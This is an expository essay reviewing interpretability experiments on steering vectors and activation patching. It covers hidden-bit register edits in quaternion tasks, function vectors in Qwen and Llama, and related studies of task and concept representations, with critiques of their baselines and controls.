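One version of the task uses the quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k. The visible part is the choice between 1, i, j and k, and we can think of the sign as the hidden bit. Each move multiplies the state from the left by i, j or one of their negatives. The order of the moves matters. Starting from 1, i then j gives ji = −k, while j then i gives ij = k. The other version uses the eight symmetries of a square, where order also matters.

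The test has four steps:

1. Give the model the moves and a correct written trace up to the current state.
2. At the token for the current hidden bit, edit the residual stream at layer 12 of 28 so that it represents the opposite bit. Leave the text as it is.
3. Let the model predict the hidden bit of the next state.
4. Check whether this is the result of applying the next move to the edited state or to the original one.

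Shih and colleagues hold the visible part fixed and take the difference between the average activations for the two values of the hidden bit. They project this difference onto a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call a register, and add the result to the activation. The projection can't lengthen the difference, so the edit is no larger than the one that occurs naturally. Four visible values give only four such differences, so it is unclear where the 16 dimensions come from. The edit reached its full effect with one direction for the quaternions and two for the square.

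The predicted bit matched the edited state in 80% of cases for the quaternions and 91% for the square. When the edit used a random subspace or one perpendicular to the register, the match rate was about 2%.

That contrast overstates the evidence. Reversing the sign of a state always reverses the sign of the next one, because m(−s) = −(ms). An edit that only randomized the bit would therefore agree half the time, so 0.50 is a better baseline than 0.02. Shih and colleagues also describe the control edits as equal in rank, not in length. A random 16-dimensional subspace of a 3,584-dimensional stream captures only about 7% of a vector's length, so unless they rescaled these edits, the controls may have been too small to have any effect.

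Two further tests are more convincing. The move-swap test keeps the edited state and changes the next move, in cases where the two moves should lead to different bits. The model's prediction fitted the actual move more often than the alternative move, by 57 percentage points for the quaternions and 68 for the square. If the edit always promoted the same bit, the difference would be about zero.

The conflicting-continuation test takes the new value from a single real occurrence of the opposite state, in a run where a different move followed and led to a different bit. After the edit, the model's output followed the current move in 80% of cases for the quaternions and 90% for the square. If the activation had carried over its old continuation, the model would have repeated the bit from the earlier run.

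Mistral-7B, fine-tuned in the same way, had agreement of 0.93 and 0.94 and scored between 0.84 and 0.89 on the other two tests. Unmodified models and models trained only on final answers stayed near chance, even though a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token in all of them. This comparison with Qwen is less informative for the quaternions, because a probe for the next hidden bit never exceeded 54% in the comparison models. They probably couldn't have computed the next state even without an edit.

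When Qwen wrote its own trace, its final answer followed the edited state in 72% of quaternion cases and 85% of square ones, counting only traces that were correct up to the edit. But after one step, the result of the edit is in the text, and the model can read it from there. The final answers therefore don't show that the edited activation kept its influence.

For the quaternions, most of the effect travels through one attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next bit. Blocking this connection removed 94% of the model's preference for the edited state. But when the connection was blocked without an edit, the model apparently still predicted the right bit in about 80% of cases. On ordinary traces it seems to have another source for the bit, perhaps the list of moves or information that moved from the token to other positions before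 layer 12. So even in this favourable case, the model may not use the edited value exactly as it uses a natural one.

### What a function vector is

Most steering experiments have no known update rule, so Shih and colleagues also examined a common kind of steering vector, the function vector. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, such as English words followed by their Spanish translations. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they called a function vector. Adding it to the stream makes the model perform the task on a prompt with no examples.

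*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives the procedure for finding these heads:

1. Average each head's output over many prompts with correct examples.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato", and the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average, and measure how far this restores the right answer.

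The function vector is the sum of the averages for the highest-scoring heads. Researchers usually add it at one layer, at the final token.

Shih and colleagues first built a function vector to flip the hidden bit in the quaternion task. On new examples, the model's next bit agreed with the flipped state in 64% of cases. They write that this approaches the register edit's 80%, but the baseline is 50%, so the function vector had about half the effect of the register edit. The function vector was 2.2 times as long as the register edit and had a cosine of only 0.25 with it. They report no move-swap test for the function vector, although the quaternion task was the one setting where they knew what each move should do.

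### The natural-size test

The next two tasks were changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, with edits at block 7, and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B, with edits at block 8. If a function vector recreates the activation that the model naturally has at that block when it performs the task, then copying the natural activation should work, and so should the function vector when shortened to the length of the natural gap.

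The receiver was a prompt with ten shuffled examples, and the donor was the same prompt with the examples correctly paired. Shih and colleagues measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. They divided this by the gain from patching the final token at the chosen layer and at every later layer. The last of those patches comes after the final block, so patching all these layers largely reproduces the donor's prediction, and the score is close to the normalised effect.

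The table gives average scores over 64 new prompts per model. The last four edits have the same length as the function vector.

| Edit at the final token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Full patch at the chosen and all later layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Full patch at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural gap | 0.007 | 0.017 |
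| Natural difference, lengthened | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference from other prompts, lengthened | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for the other task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

A full patch at one layer yields less than 2% of the gain from patching all the later layers. The function vectors work, but they are 77 times as long as the median natural gap in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

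In Llama, only the function vector had a clear positive effect, so the effect was specific to that direction among the five tested. In Qwen, three other directions had an equal or slightly larger effect, including the function vector for a different task, and a random direction produced a third of the effect. The Qwen result therefore shows little more than that the edit changes the answer.

The failure at natural size adds little to the finding that the edit had to be large. If the effect were proportional to the length of the edit, shortening Qwen's vector 77-fold would reduce its score from 0.544 to 0.007, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.032, within the uncertainty of the measured 0.017. The results therefore show no sign of an activation plateau or any other special behaviour at small sizes.

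The one-layer patch is better evidence because the donor's vector contains everything the model has computed at that token by that layer, in its natural proportions. If patching in that vector doesn't restore the task, steering can't work by recreating the vector.

### Adding the vector and then removing it

A large edit could still lead the model to form its own task representation a few layers later. To test this, Shih and colleagues added the function vector at its usual layer, then subtracted it after some blocks had run. The subtraction removes the added vector and leaves only what later blocks have written in response to it.

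Suppose a researcher adds the vector at block 7 and subtracts it after block 12. If block 9 reads the vector and writes a task representation that the rest of the network uses, the subtraction shouldn't matter, because the new representation is already in the stream. If blocks 20 to 24 read the vector directly, the subtraction removes it before they can read it, and the answer goes back to what it was. Subtracting the vector after block 24 instead would be too late to restore the original answer.

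The results fit the second pattern. Shih and colleagues tested 14 function vectors from four word tasks, seven in each model. In every case, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the vector was subtracted late. The earliest subtraction that left much of the effect came at blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and blocks 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. Many blocks had therefore processed the edited stream before their responses alone could sustain the effect, which argues against an early, self-sustaining task state. Survival after late subtraction isn't good evidence for a task state either, because by those depths comparison directions also affected the answer.

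But subtracting a fixed vector is a crude way to undo an edit. If the blocks between the edit and the subtraction have already cancelled 30% of the vector, subtracting all of it leaves −0.3 times the vector. For the vector Qwen needed in the past-tense task, this would be an edit of 23 natural gaps in the wrong direction, which could easily hide a task state the model had begun to build. A cleaner test would reset the coordinate along the vector to its value in the unedited run.

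### Was the patch too early?

A more ordinary reason for the one-layer patch to fail is that it was made too early in the network. The edits were at blocks 7 and 8, but the heads that supply the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. The donor's activation at the edited block therefore can't contain those heads' output, and the natural gap is probably small for the same reason.

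The receiver's ten shuffled examples are another obstacle, because the patch changes the residual stream only at the final token and later attention layers can still read the examples from earlier tokens. The early patch in Okamoto and Sarti's study of conversational expertise may have failed for the same reason, with later layers reading the unpatched tokens.

A full patch at one layer and one token can transfer some tasks. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a method that takes the activation at the last token of a prompt with examples and inserts it at the same place in a prompt without them. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), this worked for a task that drew on the model's knowledge when the patch was at a suitable layer. If the activation came from a prompt with three or more examples, the patched model was as accurate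 as one given real examples. On a categorisation task, accuracy stayed near chance (50%), so the information needed for that task may be spread over several tokens.

Shih and colleagues' choice of token is probably less of a problem than their choice of layer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors tend to occur only at certain colons in the prompt, and Shih and colleagues' prompts ended in "A:", just before the answer.

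The function vector may still imitate something natural, but at later layers than the one where it was added. The skip connections would carry it from block 7 to the layers that normally read the output of those heads. The subtraction test fits this explanation, because the effect depended on the carried vector until after the layers where the heads normally write.

The size of the edit is harder to reconcile with this explanation. To get a strong effect, Shih and colleagues multiplied the function vector by 15 in Qwen and by 10 in Llama, so later layers received 15 or 10 times what the heads usually contribute. A full patch and a natural-size edit just after those heads would help show whether the explanation is right.

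Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task state might exist at another layer or position, or be spread over several. They also chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there. The task, layer and edit strength therefore differ between Qwen and Llama, so the difference in specificity may have nothing to do with the models themselves.

### One edit, several questions

The tests on word tasks compare a steering vector with the model's natural activation. The register experiment instead tests whether an edit's consequences change when the next operation changes. Other researchers have used related tests.

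Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors. They told the model which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer, then reversed the assignment. If the vector promoted whatever the prompt defined as correct, its effect should have switched to the other label. The part of the effect that followed the assignment was slightly negative in both models, while another part stayed with the same label throughout. The vectors therefore don't supply a general "correct answer" signal, although there was no particular reason to expect one from a translation vector.

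*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) reports an edit whose effect appears one step later. The researchers studied two-digit sums and differences in Gemma4-12B-it, which writes numbers one digit at a time. They used distributed alignment search at layer 43 of 48, on the last token before the answer, and found 22 dimensions that control the result. They divided these into nine that affect the score of the next digit and 13 that have no direct effect on it.

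They could then patch the two groups from different donors. In one example, the receiver's answer was 31, the nine dimensions came from a first donor run with the answer 52, and the other 13 from a second with the answer 57. In such trials, the model gave the second donor's number in 69% of cases and the first donor's in 4%. When both groups came from the first donor, the model gave that donor's number in 80% of cases. The current digit was equally probable in both conditions. When Juan and colleagues supplied the shared first digit in a separate test, the most likely second digit matched that of the 13 dimensions' donor in 77.6% of cases.

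After a natural-sized edit at a single layer and token, the 13 dimensions clearly hold something the model uses later. Juan and colleagues conclude that these dimensions hold the whole number. The experiment can't rule out that they hold only the second digit, because writing that digit is the only later operation it tests. Asking the model whether the number is greater than 55 would be more informative. The edit might also work through a dormant pathway, because the researchers trained the original 22 dimensions to produce the donor's answer.

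In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) define two hidden states of a model as equivalent only if they lead to similar responses across a whole set of operations, such as comparing, inverting or combining relations. They save each state before choosing what to ask next, then record the model's responses to the operations.

Ma and colleagues' evidence that Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B have one internal code for all these operations is tentative. A single shared code described the responses more compactly than separate codes did, but states rebuilt from it gave rather different responses from the original states. The average difference was 0.33 to 0.34 on a scale whose maximum is 0.69 or 1, depending on the choice of logarithm. In a blind test on small transformers of known design, the method wrongly found a shared code in one of the 12 that had none, an error rate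 of 8%, which exceeds the 5% limit they had set.

The most direct test for ordinary concepts is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to find a direction for each word in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then swapped the coordinates for "France" and "China" while the model answered questions about France. The same edit made the model name China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question.

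Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap made the appropriate new answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 (53%). The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words, and failures were concentrated where the original activation was only weakly aligned with the word's direction.

Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token and across a band of layers rather than at a single layer, which leaves later blocks little opportunity to restore the original value. The quaternion register edit needs only one direction at one layer and token, so it is much closer to a directional patch, but the model was trained to write that value.

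The swaps also affected the model's output on some tasks and not others. After a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. The lens detected "Spanish" about as easily in both situations, so a researcher who tested only one kind of task would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.
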